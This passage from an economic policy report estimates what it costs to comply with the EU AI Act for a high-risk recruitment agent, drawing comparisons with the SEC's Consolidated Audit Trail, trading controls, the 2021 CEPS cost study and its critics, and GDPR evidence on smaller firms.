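### How the SEC cut the cost

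Many of the savings came from loosening the requirements for the database. In December 2024 the SEC relaxed the requirements for processing, searching and storing options market makers' quotes, and let the operator move working copies older than 15 days to cheaper storage. In September 2025 it relaxed the deadlines for linking orders and the rules on late records, the search tool and retention. Further changes in March 2026 included deleting data more than three years old, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Approves Cost-Saving Measures for the Consolidated Audit Trail*. The SEC put the total reduction from the 2025 budget at up to $94.1 million (MLex, *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million*, 2026).

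Agent providers can copy some of this at the design stage. A hospital with weeks to answer a discrimination claim does not need to be able to search every old trace within seconds. It could keep recent traces in fast storage for monitoring and the rest in cheaper storage.

These budgets exclude what brokers spend on preparing and sending their reports. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking brokers for that figure.

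### The dispute over who pays

According to CAT LLC, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, paid the whole cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from 2012 until a funding model was in place. In 2023 the SEC approved a model in which the exchanges and FINRA together, the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers would each pay a third. Brokers would pay two thirds in total but have no vote on the committee that runs the database. FINRA has a vote but also complains about the committee, because four exchange groups hold 21 of the 27 votes.

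In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the 2023 model in a case brought by the American Securities Association. According to the SEC's summary of the ruling, the agency had not used the CAT's actual costs in its economic analysis and had failed to justify letting exchanges pass their own third on to brokers. If exchanges could pass on everything, they would have little reason to keep costs down. The court did not object to the three-way split.

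CAT LLC then drew on its reserves. It started 2026 with $155.4 million and expected to have $23.5 million left at the end of the year. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar model that bans exchanges from passing on the fees directly and stops all billing of brokers after 31 March 2028. Opponents challenged it in court within days.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail database and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports expected savings of more than $100 million a year but does not give the baseline cost. The brokers' association SIFMA supports the change (Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*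 (2026).

The proposal may affect who controls spending more than who ultimately pays. The SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which in practice pass them on to brokers, who pass them on to their customers. But the SEC would have more reason to ask whether it needs each record if it had to justify the cost to Congress.

### Smaller trading firms and bought-in systems

The EU regulation lets a small trading firm buy software and use a test environment supplied by an exchange or a vendor, instead of building all its controls itself. The firm can also trade through a larger firm's connection to the exchange, in which case the larger firm must run its own checks on every order. The small firm is still fully responsible for its own duties and must know enough about what it buys to meet them. Several duties, including the yearly review, depend on a firm's size and complexity, but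 every firm must run the same list of checks before each order.

These provisions make buying in an obvious choice for a small firm, but they don't show how many firms chose it or gave up algorithmic trading instead. Counting small traders before and after January 2018 would not show this either, because any fall could have come from MiFID II, a much wider reform of EU financial markets that took effect on the same day as the regulation.

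The CAT's fees rise with the number of shares a broker trades, but the cost of the reporting software is closer to fixed. An agent's provider also faces mostly fixed costs, such as technical documentation, because the AI Act imposes no fee per action.

### How far the comparison goes

Trading shows that firms can log and limit software at speeds no person could follow, and that people can supervise it by exception, dealing only with what the software flags. The limit on repeated orders carries over well. Suppose the recruitment agent stops after 30 rejections in a row. If it normally rejects 70% of applicants and the decisions are independent, the expected number of false stops in a month of 10,000 applications is about:

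10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7³⁰ ≈ 0.07

That is less than one a year. A fault that made the agent reject everyone would trigger the stop within about half an hour, even if nobody was watching. With a limit of 20, the fault would affect fewer people, but the agent would be stopped falsely two or three times a month. Real applications are not fully independent, because a vacancy that attracts many unqualified people produces long runs of rejections. The provider would therefore have to set the limit from its own data.

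Such a limit would not catch the misread licence number, because one wrongful rejection among many correct ones does not change any total. Trading controls have an advantage because an order has a fixed format and a market price to compare it with, so software can block an offer to pay $500 for a $50 share. Software has no such benchmark for a nurse's suitability. The agent's tool calls do have fixed formats, so software can check the recipient of an email or the number of records in an edit, but a person or another model has to judge whether the reasons in the email are fair.

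Trading and hiring errors also differ in who bears the loss. Knight lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to want better controls. It could also measure its mistake in dollars and close its positions, at a price. When a recruitment agent wrongly rejects a nurse, the nurse bears most of the loss, and the employer may never learn of it. Employers therefore have less reason than trading firms to pay for good limits voluntarily, so more of the pressure to adopt them has to come from regulators and from applicants who bring claims.

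## The Commission's 2021 cost estimate and its critics

US regulators underestimated the cost of their trading database largely because they expected far fewer records. The European Commission's forecast for the AI Act has a different weakness when applied to agents, because it treats the cost of a system as independent of how much work the system does. The forecast comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the Commission before the Act existed. Lobbyists, officials and consultants have quoted its figures ever since, often for things the figures do not measure.

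### Hours and wages for one reference system

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which governments use to price regulatory work. They split each duty into tasks, such as checking data or holding a meeting, and took a standard time for each task from tables published by the German government. They multiplied the hours by €32, the average hourly wage in the EU's information and communication sector, and added the cost of purchases and extra staff. Their reference product was an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

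| Duty | Hours of work | Labour | Extra staff and purchases | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

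The total is 17.2% of the €170,000. Firms would do some of this work anyway, since few customers would buy an untested system, so Renda and colleagues also calculated a discounted figure for 2025 of €18,629, or 11%. The discount is mostly assumption, because they ranked industries by how much data they use and assumed that the best prepared, the IT industry, would avoid half the cost.

Several of the researchers' choices probably make the estimate too low. Industry participants told them that €32 an hour was not enough. At €75, the engineer's rate assumed earlier for setting up privacy controls, the 343 hours would cost about €25,700. The researchers found prices of €250 to €1,600 an hour for external legal advice but left it out of the estimate. They also based the estimate on the five duties in a 2020 Commission policy paper, so it omits the risk management system that the Act later required.

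The €4,390 for documents and record-keeping covers storing datasets, documenting how the firm programmed the system and what the finished system can do, protecting confidential information, and giving authorities access on request. It does not include automatic logging of what the system does in use. The startup that held the 90-minute workshop spent 32 hours on its logging tool alone.

In the model, compliance costs rise in proportion to development spending. An agent that cost €2 million to develop would count as almost 12 reference systems, and compliance would cost about €344,000 a year. It is hard to believe that paperwork costs would rise this way, since Annex IV has the same headings however much an agent cost to develop, though a more expensive agent may well need more testing.

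The method suited human oversight less than any other duty. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what kind of oversight the law would demand, or how many systems already had enough. They settled on a tenth of a data scientist's working time (€6,400), €500 of software, and 27 hours for set-up and training, which comes to €7,764 at €32 an hour. The €6,400 covers 200 hours a year, enough for 333 three-minute reviews a month. The recruitment agent produces 10,000 outcomes a month, but the estimate does not change with the number of outcomes.

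### The price of a quality management system

The other well-known figure, €193,000 to €330,000, is the estimated cost for a company with no quality management system to set one up and take one product through an outside assessment. It comes from interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of the electronics company Philips, who described a firm of 100 employees launching a medical device. Renda and colleagues then showed the numbers to a workshop, where six of 11 respondents considered them the most realistic. The firm would also pay €71,400 a year for upkeep, which covers one full-time employee (€62,400) and an outside audit (€9,000).

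The provider of a recruitment agent avoids much of the cost because it does its own conformity assessment, whereas medical devices usually need approval from an outside body.

| Item | One-off cost | Required for the recruitment agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | Yes |
| Training staff and documenting the system | €4,800 | Yes |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | Not by name, but useful for the security duties |
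| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 | No |
| Documenting one product | €10,000–30,000 | Yes |
| Outside review of that documentation | €3,000–7,500 | No |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 | €124,900–224,900 with the security system |

Upkeep costs €62,400 without the outside audit. A provider may still make a commercial decision to pay for audits because its customers want them.

Renda and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of €117,750 to €174,800 for a company that already has a quality management system, most of it for audits and the security system. Their upkeep figures are inconsistent, because their text treats the full-time employee as a normal expense for such a company, while their table lists the same €62,400 for it as for other companies.

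### How €29,277 became €31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank, used these figures to produce headline cost estimates in 2021. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all European spending on AI. The arithmetic supports this. Using the tables from the original study for 2021 to 2025:

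- the higher forecast of EU spending on AI comes to €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion;
- if only 10% of the spending goes on high-risk systems, as Renda and colleagues assumed, the cost is €3.1 billion;
- after their discount for work that firms do anyway, it is €2.4 billion;
- with the lower forecast of spending, it is €1.0 billion.

Mueller defended the larger number in an exchange with a Commission official reported by Tech Monitor. He argued that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up 35% of the economy were exposed. The official answered that the Act covers particular uses within those sectors. A hospital's appointment reminders, for example, are not high-risk merely because health care is a listed sector. Even if the 35% were right, it would not support the headline figure, because it would reduce the €31.3 billion to about €11 billion.

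The 10% may still be too low. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports that the high-risk share among 628 German AI startups significantly exceeds the Commission's original assumption. The institute, whose project had funding from the Bavarian government, classified each startup by its highest-risk use. A startup with one hiring tool and four harmless products therefore counts as high-risk, so the high-risk share is larger for startups than for systems or spending.

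Mueller and the official also argued over the discount. Mueller asked why a law was necessary if firms already test their systems thoroughly. The official replied that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' goodwill. Both can be right, because a law can cost little for firms that already test thoroughly and a lot for those that don't. The average cost depends on how many firms already do so, which nobody had measured.

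Mueller had a better case for the €400,000 figure than the replies suggest. CEPS objected that its study gave different numbers, and guessed that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400. But the study includes the same addition, and gives a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm of 100 employees. Mueller took the top of that range and applied it to a business with a turnover of €10 million. For a firm of 50 employees, Renda and colleagues calculated €216,000 to €319,000.

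The Commission official called the €400,000 figure a "truly exceptional case", arguing that most of the firms concerned already had quality management systems under product safety law. That is plausible for makers of lifts or medical devices, but much less so for a startup selling recruitment software. Product safety law has never required such a startup to have a quality management system, and Renda and colleagues themselves expected small firms to be less likely to have one. The better objection to the figure for hiring software is that about a third of the one-off cost pays for outside checks that the provider does not need.

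Haataja and Bryson add in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the study and the Commission's official impact assessment are separate sources. The impact assessment relies mainly on the study for its financial figures, but in places it interprets them differently, for example by excluding some categories of cost. Mueller's press release attributes numbers from the study to the impact assessment.

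### Later estimates and who made them

In late 2022, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, a paper from the consultancy Intellera, applied the method to an invented AI provider with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. They got four very different answers:

- €3.98 million a year, if every €170,000 of revenue counts as one reference system;
- €611,000, if only research and development spending counts;
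- €301,200, if the firm pays for software subscriptions, compliance work equal to 4% of its research and development budget, and a conformity assessment;
- €229,444, if publicly funded innovation hubs take over part of the work.

The first answer would require 71 full-time staff, nearly half the company. It is that high mainly because the method was designed for a whole economy and is applied here to a single firm, whose revenue also pays for sales, support and last year's products. Pellegrino and colleagues prefer the third approach, but its 4% is the middle of an assumed range of 2% to 6%, and varying that figure alone moves the result between about €232,000 and €370,000. Almost half of the software bill is the €71,400 from the 2021 study, which was the price of an employee and an audit, not of a subscription. Pellegrino and colleagues also left out one-off set-up costs and risk management.

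Industry associations give higher figures. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, put the initial cost for a firm of 50 at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry lobby group, and was arguing for lighter rules for makers of machinery and medical devices. Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study for the €320,000 figure, which matches that study's highest estimate for a firm of that size.

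For the upper figure, Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2025 study of European AI standards by the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband). The footnote gives the study's costs as €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, so the "initial" cost seems to include a yearly expense. The association represents more than 650 companies and experts, and says that many of the companies have neither a large compliance budget nor a legal department. It is therefore well placed to collect real invoices, but also has a reason to select the higher ones.

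DIGITALEUROPE also estimates that the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues give the same figure in their projection for 2025, but as the upper estimate for the whole world. Their upper estimate for the EU is €726 million. The match could be a coincidence, but old figures do circulate as new ones. Dotmagazine (2025) presented the €193,000 to €330,000 range as the set-up cost for small German companies more than four years after Cobbaert's interviews.

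Official figures since then have estimated savings. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission projected savings of about €297 million to €433 million for businesses, public bodies and the public. It called these estimates initial and did no new impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical. Many of the calculations reuse the original Act's impact assessment. The figures are for the Commission's proposal, which legislators changed before passing it in July 2026.

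The KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites a Commission projection of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029 and treats it as a measure of how heavy the burden was. That figure is more than ten times the amount in the AI proposal and probably refers to the wider package of digital reforms to which the proposal belonged. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

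All these numbers come from forecasts or models. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so no one can yet survey what firms spend on meeting them. The estimates differ partly because of the interests of the people producing them, but more because they count different things. They vary in whether they cover one product or a whole firm, whether they cover the first year or every year, and whether they include outside audits.

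### A formula with versions and actions

For an agent, the yearly cost needs two terms that the 2021 study lacks, one for new versions and one for the work the agent does:

C = F + S·n + V·m + a·q

Here *n* is the number of high-risk systems, *m* the number of versions that need a new conformity assessment each year, and *q* the number of actions the agents take each year. The values below are for the recruitment agent and are based on the study's prices where available and on assumptions elsewhere.

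- **F, the firm's own set-up, is €93,400.** Without outside audits or product documentation, the quality and security systems cost €114,900 to €194,900. The midpoint, spread over five years, is about €31,000 a year, and the full-time employee adds €62,400.
- **S, the cost per system, is €22,900.** This is the €29,277 minus the €6,400 for oversight staff, whose work belongs in the last term.
- **V, the cost per reassessed version, is about €10,000.** It covers 79 hours of testing, a €5,000 security test, and 75 hours to revise the technical file, half of what the study allows for writing one. With two such versions a year, the provider pays €20,000.
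- **a, the cost per action, is 10.2 cents.** A recruiter spends three minutes on each rejection at €35 an hour, and the agent rejects 70% of applicants. That makes €1.23 per application, spread over 12 actions. Log storage is too cheap to change the figure.

The table varies only the number of applications.

| Yearly cost | 500 applications a month | 10,000 a month | 100,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
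| Firm, F | €93,400 | €93,400 | €93,400 |
| System, S·n | €22,900 | €22,900 | €22,900 |
| Versions, V·m | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Actions, a·q | €7,400 | €147,000 | €1,470,000 |
| Total | €143,700 | €283,300 | €1,606,300 |
| Per application | €23.95 | €2.36 | €1.34 |

The firm's set-up makes up 65% of the total cost at small scale, but recruiters' time makes up 92% at large scale. At about 9,300 applications a month, reviewing rejections costs as much as everything else combined. The 2021 study's oversight figure of €7,764 is close to the cost of review at 500 applications a month, but too low by a factor of 19 at 10,000.

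Screening an application by hand takes ten minutes and costs €5.83. For an agent that handles 500 applications a month, compliance alone would cost four times as much as screening them by hand. But a provider rarely builds an agent for one small employer. If it sells the same agent to 20 of them, the middle column applies, and each customer's share of the first three terms is about €6,800 a year. A second high-risk agent from the same provider would add €42,900 for its own file and versions but would not increase F.

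The least certain number for the provider is *m*. If all 14 yearly changes in the earlier example proved substantial, reassessment would cost €140,000, more than the firm's set-up cost. Wages also affect the total. At €75 an hour, S would double to about €46,000 and the full-time employee would cost €146,000.

The employer has more control over *a*. Reviewing a 5% sample of outcomes instead of every rejection would cut the last term from €147,000 to €10,500 at 10,000 applications a month, and the other three terms would then make up most of the cost until the agent handled about 130,000 a month. But with sampling, most wrongful rejections would go unnoticed.

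The share of the last term that the AI Act causes is also debatable. Privacy law may already require a recruiter to consider each rejection, and an employer without an agent would pay recruiters to read the applications anyway. By the study's logic, work that a firm would do regardless is not a cost of the new law. Without that term, the Act's yearly cost is €136,300 at every scale, and nearly all of it falls on the provider. An employer deciding whether to buy the agent still has to pay for the reviews, whichever law requires them.

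## Which firms can afford to comply

The provider of the recruitment agent would pay about €136,300 a year to comply with the AI Act, excluding the cost of the recruiters' reviews, however many customers it had. A large software company could cover that with a few contracts, but a new firm may not earn that much in its first year. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, also widened the Act's concessions for smaller firms.

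### What smaller firms gain from the 2026 amendments

The concessions cover small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps, a new category in the Act. SMEs have fewer than 250 staff, and a yearly turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps exceed those limits but have fewer than 750 staff. Their turnover can be up to €150 million or their balance sheet up to €129 million, according to Orrick. The table is based on the European Union's final text of the amendments.

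| Subject | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Simplified form, as before | The same form, newly available |
| Quality management | In proportion to size, and all SMEs can now simplify some elements | In proportion to size |
| Fines | The lower of two limits, as before | The same, except for banned practices |
| EU-level test environment | Priority access | Priority access |
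| Start of the duties for hiring | December 2027 | December 2027 |

The change to quality management probably saves the most money, because firm-wide procedures and the employee who runs them make up more than two thirds of the €136,300. Every SME without partner or linked enterprises can now simplify parts of the system, which previously only firms with fewer than ten staff could do. Broadly, two companies are partners if one owns at least a quarter of the other, although the EU's definition makes exceptions for venture capital funds. A start-up that is 30% owned by a large software company would therefore not qualify.

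The Commission still has to write guidelines on which elements firms may simplify, and the law sets no deadline for doing so. If the guidelines halved the firm-wide cost, the provider's yearly bill would fall to about €89,600.

For most breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for smaller ones. A mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million now risks a fine of €4.5 million instead of €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks €60,000, less than half the cost of complying for a year. The fine alone gives a small firm little reason to comply, but regulators can also order it to take the agent off the market, which could put it out of business.

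Regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before release, offer limited help. National authorities must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, only four months before the hiring rules apply. The EU's AI Office may open another, with priority for smaller firms, but it would cover only systems whose provider, or its corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds a recruitment agent on another company's model would not qualify for the AI Office's sandbox.

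In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade association of small developers, also welcomes wider real-world testing outside sandboxes. Hiring systems could already be tested this way, and the amendments extended the option to AI in regulated products.

The extra 16 months help every provider, especially those already selling an agent. The exemption for systems already on the market covers every later unit of the same type and model if the first was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design does not change significantly. A competitor that enters in 2028 must comply from its first sale. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, so a provider that sells to public hospitals keeps this advantage for at most two years and eight months.

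### The case for the amendments and the case against

The legislators mainly argue that delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. They also argue that small mid-caps grow and innovate faster than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, says the old rules left growing companies without support as soon as they outgrew the SME limits. Firms should not have to consider their maximum fine when deciding whether to hire a 250th employee.

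ACT thinks the relief does not go far enough. It wanted more templates and practical tools, and it correctly points out that a later deadline does not lower the cost of compliance, although a firm that waits for the standards may avoid building the same thing twice. ACT also says compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros per product. That figure probably comes from the 2021 estimate, which includes outside audits that a provider of hiring systems does not need.

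Critics such as the Jacques Delors Centre warn that the harm from the amendments could outweigh the savings. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a month will process 160,000 during the 16-month delay, with no duty under the AI Act to keep logs or assign trained people to oversee the agent. Discrimination and privacy law still apply, but a rejected applicant may find it harder to prove a claim without a log.

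The legislators maintain that the changes do not reduce protection. This is convincing for the simplified form, which must still cover every element of Annex IV, but much less so for the delay and the exemption for existing designs, because both leave people without safeguards that the original law would have given them sooner. Parliament and the member states did reject one of the Commission's proposed cuts, so providers that consider a listed system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in the EU database, Lewis Silkin notes.

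### Why fixed costs favour large firms

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. The table shows this for an illustrative set-up cost of €250,000 and for the recruitment agent's yearly cost.

| Yearly revenue | Set-up cost of €250,000 | Yearly cost of €136,300 |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| €20 million | 1.25% | 0.68% |
| €200 million | 0.125% | 0.07% |

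With the simplified quality management assumed above, the smallest firm's yearly cost would fall from 6.8% to 4.5%, which is still more than 60 times the share that the largest firm pays.

A provider with five customers has to recover about €27,300 a year from each to pay for compliance, whereas one with 100 customers needs less than €1,400 from each. The larger provider can therefore charge each customer almost €26,000 a year less and still cover its compliance costs.

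Compliance costs rise with firm size because larger firms have more products, more data and more staff to train. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones, about 41 times as much. A large firm with 100 times the revenue of a smaller one would still spend a smaller share of its revenue on compliance.

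### What firms can share or buy

Small firms can close part of the gap by using shared standards and tools. A harmonised standard means they don't each have to invent a method and defend it to a regulator. Open-source tools also help. The startup in the Munich study had a logging tool running after 32 hours of work.

A platform that hosts agents can include traces, access controls, a queue for held actions and an export for the technical documentation. If these features cost the platform €2 million a year and 1,000 agent providers use them, each provider's share is €2,000 a year, much less than it would pay to build them alone.

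The provider, not the platform, has to decide and document which groups of applicants to test, how many wrongful rejections are tolerable and when a recruiter must step in, because the answers depend on how the system is used. Someone at the provider also has to run the quality management system, whose yearly upkeep of €62,400 is the largest item in the estimate. Platforms therefore reduce the engineering work much more than the management work.

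The market for cookie-consent tools suggests that suppliers of compliance tools for AI agents will appear. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracked 11,819 websites in countries under the GDPR. The number of active suppliers rose from fewer than 20 before the law applied to 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the market but quickly lost share to newcomers such as Cookiebot.

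Buying a tool did not ensure compliance, though. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research finding that most websites that asked for consent actually made users opt out, and that sites loaded cookies before users had agreed. An agent provider could likewise buy an excellent logging platform and never review the logs.

### What happened to smaller firms after the GDPR

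The GDPR is the closest large precedent because it also imposed documentation and design duties on firms of every size. Johnson and colleagues studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

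One week after the law took effect, websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15% and market concentration had risen by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated.

The rebound is hard to interpret because the use of outside suppliers had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to smaller suppliers because nobody was enforcing the law. Other evidence is mixed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how tracking companies were distributed across apps in the UK Google Play Store. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic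 review, concludes that smaller firms lost ground, but it relies partly on the same 17% figure.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because those suppliers offered better products or less legal risk. A hospital's lawyers could prefer a well-known supplier of recruitment agents for the same reasons. But the GDPR also gave websites a reason to use fewer suppliers, since each one received personal data. The AI Act creates no similar pressure to use fewer suppliers, so the shift towards large ones could be weaker.

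Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, analysed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute to the GDPR the exit of over a third of available apps and a 47.2% fall in the rate of new entry. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as entry did, so the lost apps were not all trivial. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

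The law covered any developer with users in the EU, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, which probably makes its figures too low.

These percentages should not be applied to recruitment agents. Apps earned more than two thirds of their revenue from advertising, and the GDPR reduced that revenue as well as raising costs. Employers pay for a recruitment agent directly. The reasoning behind the study carries over better. A developer enters a market if

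expected revenue > cost of development + cost of compliance

and a higher compliance cost excludes products whose developers expect only modest revenue, including some that would have turned out to be successful. The effect on exit should be smaller for agents than for apps. Existing apps had to comply with the GDPR or leave, whereas the AI Act exempts existing agents until their design changes significantly. New agents get no such exemption, so the Act is more likely to discourage entry than to cause a wave of withdrawals.

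Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller burden in running costs. They used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare firms in the EU with similar firms in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored about 26% less data than the US firms. From such changes, they estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22.4% on average, and by less for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data makes up a small part of them.

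Similarly, the provider of a recruitment agent would hardly notice if the price of the agent's logs doubled. But Demirer and colleagues measured only variable costs, which rise with the amount of data a firm uses. They did not count fixed costs, such as writing a quality management system, which matter most to a start-up. New firms could therefore face a heavy burden even though the measured total is low.

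### Do mid-sized firms bear the most?

Research on American employers found that compliance takes up the largest share of wages at firms with around 500 employees. If compliance costs were purely fixed, the share would be largest at the smallest firms. Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, combined data on the jobs at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each job to calculate what share of wages pays for compliance work. The average was 1.34%. In the published version, the share at around 500 employees was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms. An earlier version found costs at the peak nearly 40% higher than at either small or large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*.

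The National Association of Manufacturers (2023), an industry lobby, reports the opposite, estimating that federal rules cost manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff $50,100 per employee, compared with $24,800 at those with 100 or more. Environmental rules, which have little to do with selling software, explain the whole difference. Without them, the figures are $9,400 for the smallest manufacturers, $12,800 for those with 50 to 99 staff and $12,300 for the largest, which is roughly the pattern Trebbi and Zhang found.

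The wage data could still understate the burden on small firms, which may hire outside lawyers instead of compliance staff. The Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a research summary, cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. These are averages, and the share at a ten-person company could be much higher. The wage data also leave out firms that never opened because of the rules.

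Mid-sized firms probably bear the highest compliance costs relative to their size under American regulation overall. One likely reason is that many American rules exempt employers below a certain size, while the largest firms can spread the work over more staff. The AI Act has no such exemption for high-risk systems. A provider with five employees has to produce the same kinds of evidence as one with 500, so the smallest providers will probably bear the highest costs relative to their size. The new concessions reduce those costs but don't reverse the pattern. The American result is a reason to watch mid-sized firms too, because a firm with 500 staff can use the simplified documentation form but not the simplified quality management elements.

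### When adapting an agent makes a firm its provider

A firm that buys an agent instead of developing one avoids most of these costs only if it remains a deployer. Article 25, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, lists three ways a deployer can become the provider. The table applies them to hiring.

| What the firm does with another company's agent | Its role |
|---|---|
| Uses a hiring agent as the instructions describe | Deployer |
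| Puts its own name on a hiring agent already on the market | Provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Makes a substantial modification to a hiring agent, which remains high-risk | Provider |
| Sets up a general office agent to rank applicants | Provider |

The first company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. Authorities can fine a company that refuses to help.

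A company is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A start-up that adapts a general agent for hiring could therefore take on all the provider's duties without any right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them. It should check the vendor's terms before writing any code.

### Four routes for a start-up

The cheapest option is to avoid high-risk uses. A start-up could sell an agent that schedules interviews and leaves scoring and ranking candidates to others. If it relies on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, it still has to document its reasoning and register the system. It also gives up the part of hiring where an agent saves the most time. A firm could also avoid the European market, though nobody appears to have counted the agents that firms have delayed or withdrawn there because of the Act. In 2025,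 OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent later in the European Economic Area than in the United States, but the high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the delay is weak evidence of their effect.

A start-up that sells only to deployers still has its duties, but they are easier to manage because customers report errors to it directly rather than through a reseller. The start-up could instead sell a general agent and let each employer adapt it for hiring, which would make the employer the provider. Whether an employer would accept this depends on its size. At the rates used earlier, an employer with 10,000 applications a month saves about €552,600 a year in recruiters' time if recruiters review only the agent's rejections, so it could afford to spend €136,300 on compliance. An employer with 500 applications a month saves about €27,600 a year, which would not cover that cost.

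A start-up that builds on a large platform is still the provider, but the platform can reduce its engineering costs. If the platform's tools saved a quarter of the €136,300, or about €34,000 a year, they would be worth up to 28 cents per application for an agent that handles 10,000 applications a month. Some suppliers include some of these tools at no extra charge, as Anthropic does with its classifier checks on several plans. The risk is that the start-up comes to depend on the platform, which can raise its prices, change its model or start selling its own recruitment agent.

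A start-up that complies in full can sell to employers too small to become providers themselves. If each customer receives 500 applications a month and saves €27,600 a year, the start-up needs five customers for their combined savings to exceed its compliance costs, or four with the simplified quality management assumed earlier. The real minimum is higher, because these savings also have to pay for developing and running the agent and leave the customers better off. With 20 such customers, compliance would cost about a quarter of the savings. The difficult period is before the start-up reaches that size, because it must complete most of the compliance work before its first sale.
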